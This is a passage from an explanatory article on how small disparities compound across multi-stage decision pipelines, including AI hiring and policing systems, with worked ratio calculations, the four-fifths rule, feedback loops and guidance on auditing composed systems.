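# How small biases at each stage add up in multi-step AI decision pipelines, and how to audit for them

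## What a decision pipeline is and what it means for bias to accumulate

A decision pipeline is a series of decisions that a case passes through before reaching a final outcome. A job application goes through a search, a shortlist and an interview; a criminal case goes through arrest, charging, trial and sentencing. AI systems now carry out some or all of these steps in many settings. Bias accumulates when small differences in how two groups fare at each step add up to a large difference in their final outcomes, even though no single step looks alarming.

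A police department might run a system with three components on street video. The first detects people in the footage and crops their faces. The second compares each face with a database and attaches a name. The third combines name, place and time to recommend whom officers should question. This example is invented but plausible. According to Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026), AI increasingly shapes whom police stop and how they analyse evidence. Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* describes software that can process hours of footage in minutes, making it easier to track one person from a crowd. In research, *ARGOS* (2026) has an AI agent question a simulated witness and then search many cameras for the person described, ruling out candidates who could not have travelled from one camera to the next in time.

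*Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (2026) reports the views of nine police officers, five of whom stressed that features like suspect identification help to narrow an investigation but cannot replace human judgment. That seems sensible, but detectives can apply their judgment only to the names left after the tool has narrowed the list.

### Pass rates and ratios

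A *stage* is a decision point where the pipeline passes a case on, stops it or scores it. A stage's *pass rate* is the share of cases it receives that it passes on. The *stage ratio* is one group's pass rate divided by another's, counting only people who reached that stage. The *end-to-end ratio* is the same calculation for the whole pipeline, from entry to final outcome.

Some made-up numbers for the footage system show how the two can differ. Suppose 20,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, walk past the cameras, and none of them was involved in the crime under investigation.

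| Stage | Group A passed on | Group B passed on | Stage ratio (B to A) | Ratio since entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a usable face | 10,000 (50%) | 11,000 (55%) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Attach a name | 2,000 (20%) | 2,420 (22%) | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| Recommend questioning | 1,000 (50%) | 1,331 (55%) | 1.10 | 1.33 |

At each stage, members of group B are 10% more likely to go forward. They are 33% more likely to pass through every stage, and police question 331 more of them. Because everyone in the example is innocent, the entire gap is an *unwarranted disparity*, meaning a difference in decision rates between groups that are alike in the quality the decision is supposed to track. Real groups may differ in that quality, in which case an auditor cannot tell from the ratio alone how much of the gap is unwarranted.

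The best-known benchmark for how large a disparity should cause concern comes from US employment regulation. Under the *four-fifths rule* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the collected rules of US federal agencies, a hiring procedure attracts attention when it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. The rule may not last in its present form. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the underlying guidelines has gone to the White House for review. The 80% threshold is still a useful yardstick. If the table described a hiring pipeline, group A's pass rate would be above the threshold at each stage, at 91% of group B's, but its end-to-end rate would fall below it, at 75% of group B's.

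In a hiring pipeline, though, the disadvantaged group would be A. When a pipeline hands out benefits, such as interviews or loans, the harm falls on people whom a stage drops, but when it hands out burdens, such as suspicion or detention, the harm falls on people whom a stage passes on. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule mechanically to the footage system would flag group A for its low selection rate, even though innocent people benefit from being questioned less often. The same component can help people in one pipeline and harm them in another. For example, a face detector that misses people spares them in a police search but locks them out at an automated passport gate.

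The hiring service of Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, is a real pipeline that hands out a benefit. It has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords. The analyst then searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, which returns a subset of profiles. The analyst builds a shortlist from these, and the employer interviews candidates and decides. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022. The audit computed a ratio of selection rates for each group at each transition between stages, using 0.80 as a benchmark and explicitly not as a legal verdict.

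The audit found no statistically significant difference between men and women in aggregate, but women's shortlisting ratio for mid-salary jobs was 0.786, and women aged 46 to 55 had a ratio of 0.77. An aggregate result can therefore miss disparities within particular groups or job categories, just as checking each stage separately can miss a disparity that builds up across the pipeline. The records also included no one aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. Even an end-to-end ratio can't detect that gap, because it counts only people who entered the pipeline.

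### Filter, chain and loop

Pipelines also differ in what a later stage receives from an earlier one. In the simplest kind, a *filter*, one stage drops cases and the next handles the rest. *Cumulative Disadvantage in the American Criminal Justice System* (Kurlychek and Johnson, 2019), a review of research on policing, prosecution and the courts, gives the example of a prosecutor who declines a case and so effectively removes it from the system. The platform search in Barcelona also works as a filter. The agency has no record of the make-up of the profiles that the search left out, so it cannot tell whether some groups are less likely to appear.

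Because a filter changes who reaches the next stage, the statistics of that stage describe only the people who got that far, and they can mislead. Some studies in Kurlychek and Johnson's review find that minority defendants are more likely than white defendants to have their cases dismissed by prosecutors. Scholars often attribute this to prosecutors correcting bad arrests. If they are right, the favourable ratio at dismissal results from an unfavourable one at arrest and offsets only part of the earlier harm. Later stages can shrink a gap as well as widen it, so accumulation has to be established case by case.

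In a *chain*, later stages receive the outputs of earlier ones. The recommending component of the footage system receives a name and perhaps a match score along with the case. If it treats an uncertain match as certain, the error not only lets the case through but also makes it look strong. This is *amplification*, in which a bias grows because a later stage relies on, or reacts to, an earlier output. Human institutions have the same structure. Judges often rely on the sentencing recommendations of other court officials, as Kurlychek and Johnson note, and earlier decisions can also depend on later ones, since police may hold off on arrests for crimes that they know a prosecutor will not charge.

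AI agents naturally form chains, with one agent's output becoming another's input. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) argues that, because of this, an early influence, such as which tool an agent picks, shapes everything the agent produces afterwards. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) summarises experiments by Li, Gao and Wang in which bias grew as it moved through systems of several agents. It is less clear how far this applies to the personal agents that people use. In November 2026, *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) still listed the accumulation of disparities across tasks as a question for future work.

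A *loop* feeds a pipeline's outcomes back into it as data. The usual example is predictive policing. Software sends patrols to places with many recorded crimes, the patrols record more crimes there, and the software then sends more patrols. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same example for feedback, one of the nine sources of bias it lists, and gives detecting the loop and bringing in data from outside it as remedies.

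Laufer (2019), in the Princeton undergraduate thesis *Compounding Injustice*, used Philadelphia court records to look for a feedback loop in criminal sentencing. The thesis found evidence that incarceration itself raises the chance of later convictions, after controlling for known predictors of reoffending. If that is right, when a high risk score leads to prison, it makes the person more likely to be convicted again, as the score predicted. The evidence is observational and comes from one city, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't establish how large the effect is.

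Laufer's theoretical chapters use the Pólya urn, a standard model of reinforcement. An urn holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. After one draw, the odds are two to one in favour of the colour drawn. In the long run, the share of red balls can settle anywhere between none and all, with every value equally likely, even though the rule favours neither colour. Similarly, two people or neighbourhoods that start out identical can end up far apart because of early luck, and an analyst who sees only the later data would mistake the gap for a real difference between them. An initial bias makes this worse, because reinforcement preserves the bias on average and hides its source.

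AI systems can create feedback loops through their own training data. *LLM Biases* (2026) uses a theoretical model of recommendation systems to show that retraining on data shaped by AI agents makes the next model reproduce and amplify the patterns in that data. The long-run variety of recommendations depends on how much of the signal still comes directly from users.

Real systems mix these shapes. The footage system is a filter at detection and a chain at recommendation. It becomes a loop once the people officers question are added to the database that the identifying component searches.

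### Two senses of cumulative disadvantage

Criminologists call the build-up of unequal treatment over successive decisions *cumulative disadvantage*. The term covers two ideas, which Kurlychek and Johnson distinguish by comparing them to credit card debt.

On one understanding of accumulation, an existing disadvantage causes further disadvantage, just as a larger unpaid debt accrues more interest each month. The inequality must grow over time, so a large but steady gap between groups would not count.

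In the other understanding, bias accumulates when several disadvantages affect a person at once. A characteristic such as race has direct effects, as when an official treats people differently because of it, and indirect effects through income, schooling or neighbourhood. These effects add up and also interact, so their combined effect can be worse than their sum. Kurlychek and Johnson point to research in which young Black or Hispanic men often receive the harshest treatment, especially if they are unemployed. A comparison by race alone would miss much of this pattern because it averages over age, sex and employment.

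The counts in the invented table above fit two explanations, so an auditor can't use them to tell which is right. Each of the three components may have its own 10% tilt, for separate reasons. Or only the detector may have one, capturing group B's faces more often. The extra sightings would then make a match more likely, and a match with many sightings would be more likely to lead to a recommendation. The two cases need different repairs. Fixing the detector removes nearly the whole gap if the later tilts depend on it, but leaves group B 21% more likely to face questioning if they are independent.

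An auditor needs different data for each of the two senses. To show that inequality builds on itself, the auditor needs longitudinal data, which follow the same people or cases from stage to stage. Separate summary tables for each stage are not enough because they don't link a person's outcomes across stages. To show overlapping disadvantages, the auditor needs many characteristics for each person and statistical models that estimate indirect and interactive effects. The Barcelona records are thin in this respect, since Galdón-Clavell had no data on candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience, and 24% of the records lacked gender. Kurlychek and Johnson suggest that neither approach may be enough alone when both processes occur together.

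### From Merton to the National Research Council

The idea that bias accumulates began as an idea about advantage. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown scientists get too little for comparable work. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have are given more and those who have little lose even that.

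Merton explained this in part as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Readers expect a paper by an eminent scientist to matter, so they read it with more care and get more out of it, which confirms the expectation. Similarly, institutions of proven excellence receive more resources and attract more of the promising students, a process Merton called cumulative advantage. Six American universities had trained 22% of doctoral graduates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69% of those who went on to win a Nobel prize. These figures alone do not prove cumulative advantage, because the six may also have been better at spotting talent or at teaching it.

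The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), a report by a US expert panel, applied the idea to discrimination. Chapter 11 warns that researchers who measure discrimination separately in hiring, evaluation, promotion and pay may find a small effect each time and conclude that discrimination hardly matters, even when the small effects add up to a large one. The panel wrote that discrimination can accumulate across generations, across domains such as housing and employment, and through successive steps within one domain. A decision pipeline is an example of the third.

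Measures taken at a single moment miss such a process for two reasons. They leave out feedback, in which past discrimination makes future discrimination more likely, as when a teacher's low expectations depress a pupil's results and the results then justify the expectations. They also tend to treat earlier outcomes as given. A study of wages will normally control for education, which is the right way to test whether employers discriminate but hides any earlier discrimination by schools. Similarly, an auditor who tests the recommending component of the footage system on people with equal match scores will miss any bias in the scores.

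The panel acknowledged that it had little evidence and called its chapter "necessarily quite speculative". It said that measuring accumulation requires a theory of how one decision affects the next, longitudinal data, and a credible way to tell when discrimination has occurred. As an example of a disadvantage that faded, it cited Sacerdote's finding that descendants of enslaved Americans caught up in literacy with descendants of free Black Americans within two generations of the Civil War.

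Fifteen years later, Kurlychek and Johnson still found empirical studies of accumulation in the justice system surprisingly rare. Software pipelines should make such studies easier, since a case can go from entry to outcome in seconds and every component can log its output under the same case number. But someone has to keep those logs. According to Galdón-Clavell, the Barcelona agency kept no record of the keywords its analysts chose or of their reasons for leaving a candidate off a shortlist.

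## Choosing a measure and calculating the combined effect

To calculate how disparities combine, an auditor needs to know how many people from each group entered and passed each stage. The arithmetic is then mostly multiplication. Deciding whom to count and which comparison to report is harder, because a disparity can grow through a pipeline by one reasonable measure and shrink by another.

### Counting people in and out

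The count needs a starting population. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell compared the agency's candidates with the city's labour force, using official survey figures for 2019 to 2021 on gender, age and region of origin. This outside benchmark revealed that over-55s were missing from the agency's candidates.

The auditor also has to choose a unit of analysis. Each Barcelona entry pairs a candidate with a vacancy, so someone whom the agency considered for ten vacancies appears ten times. This works well for measuring how the agency handles each application, but less well for measuring what happens to people. If every entry has an independent 10% chance of leading to a shortlist, a candidate with ten entries has a 65% chance of making at least one shortlist, and a candidate with five has a 41% chance. Two groups with the same rate per entry could therefore have quite different prospects if members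 of one group typically have more entries.

Combining data from different jobs can hide a disparity, as it did in Barcelona. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) argues that auditors should analyse each position separately when one vendor's algorithm screens applicants for many employers.

Next, the auditor lists the stages at which a case can drop out or pick up a score, which may not include every step in the organisation's own flow chart. In Barcelona, the first two of the seven stages remove no candidates, because they deal only with the vacancy. An auditor can calculate ratios only for moves between the statuses in the agency's records, such as registered, matched, shortlisted or hired. The ratio for the final move is doubtful, because the agency does not systematically collect data on what happens after it hands over a shortlist.

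For each stage and each group, the auditor then records how many people enter and how many advance. The number advancing from one stage should equal the number entering the next. If it doesn't, people are being lost between stages, perhaps because they withdrew or a system lost their files, and it is safest to treat that loss as a separate stage.

### Ratio and gap

Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, enter a pipeline with three stages. Each stage passes 45% of the group A members who reach it and 50% of the group B members who reach it.

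| After stage | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | Ratio, B to A | Ratio, A to B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 (45%) | 5,000 (50%) | 1.11 | 0.90 | 5 |
| 2 | 2,025 (20.25%) | 2,500 (25%) | 1.23 | 0.81 | 4.75 |
| 3 | 911 (9.1%) | 1,250 (12.5%) | 1.37 | 0.73 | 3.4 |

The ratio moves further from 1 at each stage, while the gap gets smaller.

The ratio grows because a group's chance of getting through the whole pipeline is the product of its pass rates, so the end-to-end ratio is the product of the stage ratios:

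end-to-end ratio = stage ratio 1 × stage ratio 2 × stage ratio 3

This holds exactly, as long as each pass rate comes from the people who actually reached that stage. (Where stages depend on one another, a test on some other set of cases may give different rates.)

The gap is calculated differently. Each stage shrinks the existing gap, because it drops people from both groups, and then adds a new gap among those who remain. At stage 2, half of the original 5-point gap remains, which is 2.5 points. The stage's pass rate is also 5 percentage points lower for the 45% of group A who reach it, which adds 2.25 points, for a total of 4.75. After ten such stages, members of group B would be 2.9 times as likely as members of group A to get through, but the gap would be only 0.06 points.

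The gap can also grow. If each stage passed 95% of group B and 85.5% of group A, the stage ratio would still be 0.90, but the gap would grow from 9.5 points after one stage to 23 after three. The ratio and the gap tend to give conflicting results in pipelines that drop most people.

*Measuring health disparities* (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015) explains when the gap and the ratio move in opposite directions, a long-standing problem in health research. When both groups' rates fall, the ratio narrows only if the gap shrinks by a larger percentage than the lower group's rate does. Between stages 1 and 2 of the running example, group A's rate falls by 55% and the gap by 5%, so the ratio widens. Infant mortality in the United States followed the same pattern. Between 1950 and 1988, the gap between Black and white infants fell from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births, while the ratio of the Black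 rate to the white rate rose from 1.64 to 2.07.

Moonesinghe and Beckles count a smaller gap as progress even when the ratio gets worse. That makes sense when a falling rate means that fewer babies die, but much less sense in a pipeline. The gap narrows at stage 2 only because that stage drops more than half of everyone, and stage 2 is just as biased against group A as stage 1. An auditor who looked only at the gap would wrongly conclude that stages 2 and 3 repaired some of the damage.

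The ratio is therefore the better measure for following a disparity from stage to stage. The gap is still useful for showing the size of the harm, since a gap of 3.4 percentage points among 10,000 people means about 339 fewer members of group A get through. It's best to publish both, along with the underlying rates. Harper, King and Young (2013) note in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* that the choice of scale can change whether inequality appears to be rising or falling, and that empirical studies do not often present both.

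Galdón-Clavell reports that in the Barcelona audit, the gender gap in shortlisting narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. This may well be real progress, but readers need the underlying rates to tell. If the rates had fallen from 65% and 58.5% to 13% and 11.7% (invented figures), the gap would have narrowed by just as much, but the ratio between the rates would have stayed at 0.90.

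The ratio's own weakness is that it depends on whether the auditor counts people who pass or people who drop out. In the running example, stage 1 drops 55% of group A and 50% of group B, a ratio of 1.10. By the end, the pipeline has dropped 90.9% and 87.5%, a ratio of 1.04. So the same decisions show a narrowing disparity if the auditor counts people who drop out, but a widening one if the auditor counts people who pass. *Race and Mortality Revisited* points out that the gap is the same size whichever outcome one counts. But the gap also changes with how common the outcome is. In the article's hypothetical test, lowering the pass mark cuts the gap between two groups from 17 percentage points to 8.

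Some analysts prefer the odds ratio, which compares each group's odds of passing (the number who pass divided by the number who don't). It shows a disparity of the same size whether one counts passes or failures, but it doesn't multiply across stages. Group A's odds ratio is 0.82 at every stage. Multiplying these ratios gives 0.55, but the true end-to-end odds ratio is 0.70. Only ratios of pass rates multiply across stages, so an auditor needs these to calculate the combined effect.

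### The allowance per stage

If passing is a benefit, group A is the disadvantaged group, and its ratio of 0.90 at each stage meets the four-fifths rule, but its ratio of 0.73 across the whole pipeline does not. The footage figures also met the rule at each stage and failed it overall.

An auditor can also work backwards from the threshold. If a pipeline has k stages and each has the same ratio r, the end-to-end ratio is r multiplied by itself k times. Keeping the whole at 0.8 or above requires

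rᵏ ≥ 0.8, and therefore r ≥ 0.8^(1/k)

| Number of stages | Lowest ratio each stage can have if the whole is to stay at 0.8 | Ratio for the whole if each stage is at exactly 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.928 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.978 | 0.11 |

A ten-stage pipeline could satisfy the four-fifths rule at every stage and still pass the disadvantaged group at about a ninth of the other group's rate. This is an extreme case, because every stage would have to disadvantage the same group by the most the rule allows. But the per-stage minimums in the middle column are strict even for short pipelines. If a three-stage pipeline passes half of group B at each stage, it would have to pass at least 46.4% of group A at each stage to satisfy the rule overall.

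The stages need not share the allowance equally. If one of three stages has a ratio of 0.85 for reasons the operator can defend, the ratios of the other two must multiply to at least 0.94, or about 0.97 each. A stage that favours the disadvantaged group allows somewhat lower ratios at the other stages, but it can't help people whom an earlier stage dropped.

The allowance is a planning tool, and it is as arbitrary as the 0.8 it comes from. Under the regulation, reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, so a ratio of 0.81 for the whole pipeline does not rule out adverse impact. An auditor also needs a great many cases to distinguish a stage ratio of 0.978 from 1.

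### When fairness factors multiply

So far the calculation has compared everyone in one group with everyone in the other, but comparing equally qualified people is usually more important. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) proved a multiplication rule for that comparison in *Fair Pipelines*.

They began with *equal opportunity*, a standard under which qualified people have the same chance of a favourable decision whichever group they belong to, and added a factor to it. A decision satisfies (1+ε)-equal opportunity if a qualified minority applicant's chance is at least 1+ε times that of a qualified majority applicant. When ε is zero, qualified minority applicants must have at least the same chance as qualified majority applicants. A positive ε requires a higher chance for them, to compensate for bias elsewhere.

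Take a company that interviews some applicants and hires some of those it interviews. Among people who are qualified for the job, let m₁ be a majority applicant's chance of an interview, and m₂ the chance of a job after an interview. Let n₁ and n₂ be the same chances for a minority applicant. The proof makes three assumptions:

- At the interview stage, n₁ ≥ (1+ε)m₁.
- At the hiring stage, n₂ ≥ (1+δ)m₂, where δ is that stage's own boost.
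- The company hires nobody without an interview.

Because every hire has had an interview, a qualified majority applicant's overall chance of a job is m₁m₂, and a qualified minority applicant's is n₁n₂. Multiplying the two inequalities gives

n₁n₂ ≥ (1+ε)(1+δ) × m₁m₂

The pipeline as a whole therefore satisfies equal opportunity with a factor of (1+ε)(1+δ).

The problem is the assumption about interviews, which Bower and colleagues call "a bit troublesome". It concerns people who are qualified for the *job*, but whoever chooses the interviewees usually judges something else, such as the quality of a résumé. Someone excellent at the job could have a poor résumé because nobody showed them how to write one.

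Suppose that 80% of qualified majority applicants and 60% of qualified minority applicants have a good résumé, where "qualified" means they would do the job well. The company interviews only applicants with a good résumé, then hires half of the qualified people it interviews, regardless of group. Each stage is fair by its own standard, yet the company hires 40% of qualified majority applicants and only 30% of qualified minority applicants, a ratio of 0.75.

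So a pipeline can be unfair even when each of its stages is fair. *From Models to Systems* (2024), a paper on recommender systems, notes that Dwork and colleagues later reached similar conclusions for individual fairness, which applies to individuals rather than comparing groups as equal opportunity does. To get an end-to-end figure for qualified people by multiplying, an auditor has to use the same definition of "qualified" at every stage, the one that matters for the final decision.

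Bower and colleagues also give a toy example in which a company interviews 20 of 100 applicants and hires two. Ninety applicants are from the majority and 10 are from the minority, with the same proportion qualified in each group. The table shows the expected numbers in four cases, where "3 times" means that a minority applicant has three times a majority applicant's chance at that stage.

| Minority's relative chance at interview | Minority's relative chance at hiring | Interviewed (majority, minority) | Hired (majority, minority) |
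|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Equal | 15, 5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Equal | 3 times | 18, 2 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| 3 times | One third | 15, 5 | 1.8, 0.2 |
| One third | 3 times | 19.3, 0.7 | 1.8, 0.2 |

(A factor of 3 means an ε of 2, which is outside the range from 0 to 1 that the definition allows, but the arithmetic works all the same.)

A boost has the same expected effect on hiring at either stage. Bower and colleagues suggest that this could matter for policy, since the public may accept a preference at interview more readily than one at hiring. In each of the bottom two rows, one stage strongly disfavours the minority but the other offsets it, so both groups have the same chance of a job and an auditor who saw only the hires would find nothing wrong.

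These are averages, though, and each hiring round has a whole number of interviewees. In the bottom row, many rounds would have no minority interviewee, and then no preference at the hiring stage could help. Bower and colleagues similarly warn that a later stage cannot necessarily correct an unfair first one. They did not study whether a small bias at the start of a pipeline can grow into a large one by the end, and left that question for future work.

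### Small penalties and strict cut-offs

Many stages score people and pass those above a cut-off. A bias in such a stage is a penalty on the score, and its effect on the ratio depends heavily on how selective the stage is.

Suppose scores in both groups follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread, and biased scoring lowers every group A score by 0.1 standard deviations. This shift is small enough that the two curves would overlap almost completely.

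| Share of group B above the cut-off | Share of group A above it | Ratio, A to B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.1% | 0.98 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 46.0% | 0.92 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 8.4% | 0.84 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 4.05% | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.76% | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The same penalty has little effect when nearly everyone passes, but is enough to fail the four-fifths rule when only 1% do. It rejects anyone in group A who would otherwise have scored less than 0.1 standard deviations above the cut-off. That is about 8% of those who would have passed if the group's pass rate without the penalty is 50%, and about 24% if it is 1%. The share is larger at 1% because the curve thins out so quickly at its far end that most people above a high cut-off are only just above it.

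An auditor therefore can't apply a stage ratio from one setting to another. A vendor might test a scoring model with a lenient cut-off, report a ratio of 0.92, and sell the model to a client who uses it to pick the top 1%. If passing is a burden, as with a fraud flag that only a few people receive, the strict cut-off makes things worse for whichever group scores higher.

The ratio also depends on how often the penalty applies. One cut to the top 1% gives a ratio of 0.76. Two successive cuts to the top 10% let through the same share of group B, but if each uses a new, independent score and applies the penalty again, the ratio is 0.70. Seven successive cuts to the top half, scored the same way, let through slightly fewer people and give a ratio of 0.56. If the later stages reuse the first score, the penalty applies only once, and the ratio for the top 1% stays at 0.76 regardless of the number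 of cuts.

### Simulated promotions

The best-known demonstration of small biases adding up is a 1996 computer simulation by Martell, Lane and Emrich. It modelled promotions in a company with eight levels, in which women received slightly lower performance ratings than men. *Why so Few, Still?*, a review of the obstacles facing women faculty of color, reports that after a "1% downgrade" to women's evaluations, men held 65% of the highest positions once new employees had replaced all the original ones. With equal numbers of men and women joining, the end-to-end ratio is 0.54.

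Calling the bias a "1% downgrade" makes it sound smaller than it was. In the simulation, gender explained 1% of the *variance* in ratings, which is a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. On a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, that is 2 points, whereas cutting an average rating by 1% would take off half a point.

It is also unclear how much of the result comes from bias building up over successive promotions. If a company with 10 top jobs among about 1,400 employees applied a penalty of 0.2 standard deviations to women's scores once and filled those jobs directly from the highest scorers, the normal curve predicts that about 64% of the jobs would go to men. That is nearly the simulated figure, so a strict enough cut-off can produce most of the disparity without any accumulation.

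In *Simulating Gender Stratification*, Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007) ran a larger version with companies of 757, 3,578 and 27,531 managers, on five, six and seven levels respectively. Smaller companies tended to keep more women in the upper levels, partly because there were fewer competitions between the bottom and the top, as the multiplication rule would predict. Even a 5% bias in ratings, on its own, left the proportion of women in the upper levels above the study's target of 17%. Female chief executives became very scarce only when the simulation combined this bias with other obstacles. For example, dividing the company into line and staff jobs reduced their share to between 5% and 10%, depending on the company's size.

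*Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* (Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald, 2024) provides the most thorough check of the 1996 simulation. It replicated the simulation and found that the result appears only after decades of typical promotion cycles, and only if the difference in average ratings stays constant, ratings are equally spread out among women and men, and people leave at random and at a low, steady rate. The bias had a weaker effect when leaving depended more strongly on good or poor performance.

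These conditions weaken the simulation as an account of real companies, but some of them matter less in software. A pipeline doesn't need decades to put a case through ten stages, and a model that nobody updates will apply much the same bias to every case, whereas bias in a company can vary as managers change. The condition about leaving is still a problem, because people drop out of real pipelines for reasons connected with their scores, so an auditor has to check who drops out.

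Meldgin and colleagues also found that differences in the spread of ratings can often matter more than differences in the average. They suggest that developing talent and recognising high performers might do more for women at the top than programmes to reduce bias in evaluations. A simulation is limited support for that suggestion, but the point about spread is easy to verify. Suppose groups A and B have the same average score, but group A's standard deviation is 10% smaller. The ratio is exactly 1 at a cut-off that half of each group passes, but it falls to 0.49 at a cut-off that only 1% of group B passes, which is far worse than the 0.76 that came from lowering every score.

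A scoring model can easily produce this pattern. If it has less information about one group, it tends to give that group's members scores near the middle, with few very high or very low ones. An auditor who compared only average scores, or tested only a lenient cut-off, would miss it.

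## Why stages tested separately can mispredict the whole

The multiplication rule for stage ratios is exact when the auditor measures each stage on the people who reach it, but sometimes the auditor can't. For example, a company may have bought three components from three vendors, each of which supplies its own test report. These reports describe *isolated tests*, which run one stage on a fixed set of cases, not on the cases that earlier stages let through. Multiplying the results of isolated tests can make the total disparity look larger or smaller than it is.

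For one group in a three-stage pipeline, the exact calculation is

(passed stage 1 ÷ entered) × (passed stage 2 ÷ passed stage 1) × (passed stage 3 ÷ passed stage 2) = passed stage 3 ÷ entered

The intermediate counts cancel, so the result is right however the stages depend on one another. An isolated test of stage 2 replaces the second fraction with the pass rate of some other set of people. The two rates usually differ because successive stages tend to select for related qualities, so people who pass one are more likely than average to pass the next. The ratio between the groups can still be right if the error is proportionally the same for both, but an auditor has no reason to assume that it is.

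### Shared scores and earlier verdicts

In the running example, each of the three stages passes 45% of group A and 50% of group B. Suppose those rates come from testing each stage separately, and all three stages use the same score and cut-off, perhaps because they call the same model. Stage 1 then removes everyone that stages 2 and 3 would have removed.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
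| Pass stage 1 | 45% | 50% | 1.11 |
| Pass stage 2, among those who reach it | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Pass stage 3, among those who reach it | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Pass the whole pipeline | 45% | 50% | 1.11 |
| Prediction from isolated tests | 9.1% | 12.5% | 1.37 |

The isolated tests wrongly predict that group A's pass rate will fall below the four-fifths threshold. The error is smaller when the scores only partly overlap. If two stages use normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.5, the ratio after both stages is 1.17, compared with 1.23 for independent scores.

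Isolated tests can also underestimate a disparity, typically when a later stage uses an earlier verdict as evidence. Suppose stage 1 passes 45% of group A and 50% of group B, and rates everyone it passes "good" or "excellent". It rates 30% of the people it passes from group A as excellent and 40% of those from group B, although the two sets of people are equally able. Stage 2 passes 80% of the people rated excellent and 30% of those rated good, so it passes 45% of the people who reach it from group A and 50% of those from group B.

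A tester who tested stage 2 on files without ratings, or with the same mix of ratings for both groups, would find no disparity. If stage 3 relies on biased ratings from stage 2 in the same way, the ratio predicted from isolated tests is 1.11 for the whole pipeline, but the true ratio is 1.37. The error is the same size as in the shared-score example but in the opposite direction.

In experiments with AI agents, bias in the whole system has been both higher and lower than separate tests would suggest. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) reports one group of three language models that was more biased than any of its members and another that was less biased than any of its members. In one set of tests on five models, *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues,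 2026) compared the effect of biasing every agent at once with the sum of the effects of biasing each agent separately. The combined effect was nearly twice the sum for one model and less than the sum for three.

### When the survivors differ

Even a correct stage ratio is easy to misread, because an earlier stage may have left one group with stronger candidates than the other. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 job applicants, 40 strong and 60 moderate. Stage 1 passes all the strong applicants, but only a quarter of group A's moderate ones and half of group B's. Stage 2 passes 80% of the remaining strong applicants and 40% of the moderate ones, regardless of group.

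| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 40 strong, 60 moderate | 40 strong, 60 moderate |
| Pass stage 1 | 40 strong, 15 moderate (55 in all) | 40 strong, 30 moderate (70 in all) |
| Pass stage 2 | 32 strong, 6 moderate (38 in all) | 32 strong, 12 moderate (44 in all) |
| Pass rate at stage 2 | 69% | 63% |

Group A does better at stage 2 entirely because stage 1 held its moderate candidates to a higher standard. As a result, 73% of the group A candidates who reach stage 2 are strong, compared with 57% of group B's. Looking at stage 2 alone, the difference looks like favouritism towards group A.

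The A-to-B ratios are 0.79 for stage 1 and 1.10 for stage 2, which multiply to 0.86 (38 divided by 44). If stage 2 had been tested separately on all the applicants, it would have passed 56 from each group, a ratio of 1.00, and the predicted ratio for the whole pipeline would have been 0.79. The actual disparity is smaller because stage 2 rejects most of the extra moderate candidates that stage 1 let through from group B.

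Suppose the company decides that stage 2 must pass both groups at the same rate, instead of 69% for group A and 63% for group B. If it lowers group A's rate to 63%, about 35 of the group's members pass instead of 38. If the cut is spread evenly, stage 2 passes 73% of group A's strong candidates and 36% of its moderate ones, while equally qualified people in group B still pass at 80% and 40%. The end-to-end ratio falls from 0.86 to 0.79. Raising group B's rate to 69% would have the same effect on the ratio. Either way, stage 2 now discriminates against group A, but an auditor who compared only stage 2's raw pass rates would find nothing wrong.

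To judge stage 2, the auditor has to compare candidates of the same quality, using a measure that doesn't come from stage 1. That comparison also shows that strong candidates do equally well in both groups, but only 10% of group A's moderate candidates get through the pipeline, compared with 20% of group B's. The overall ratio of 0.86 would satisfy the four-fifths rule, even though the ratio is 0.50 for moderate candidates, who make up more than half of the applicants.

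### Fair parts, unfair whole

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied in general terms what happens when someone builds a system out of fair components. They worked mainly with *individual fairness*, which requires similar people to have similar chances. For each task, a measure D gives the distance between any two people on a scale from 0 to 1. A decision is individually fair if, for every pair of people u and v,

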